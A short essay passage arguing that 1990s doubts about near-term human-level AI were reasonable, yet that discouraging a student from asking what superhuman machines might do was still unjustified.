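Given what people knew in 1995, it was reasonable to think human-level AI was unlikely within the next few decades. Nobody had the computing power or the text to train a modern language model, and a government that had spent billions on general AI that year would probably have wasted most of the money. The later success of language models does not prove the modest researchers wrong, because most of them doubted that human-level AI would come soon, and thirty years later people still dispute whether it has come. The voters who later chose "never" at Dartmouth had much weaker grounds for their view.

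The doubts were reasonable, but they do not excuse the penalties. Suppose neural networks had stopped improving in 2012 and AI had entered another winter. People would now praise the field's restraint, and a student who had asked in 1995 what superhuman machines might do would look naive. Her question would still have been sensible, because nobody could rule out such machines, and her professors would still have had no good reason to discourage her from working on it.
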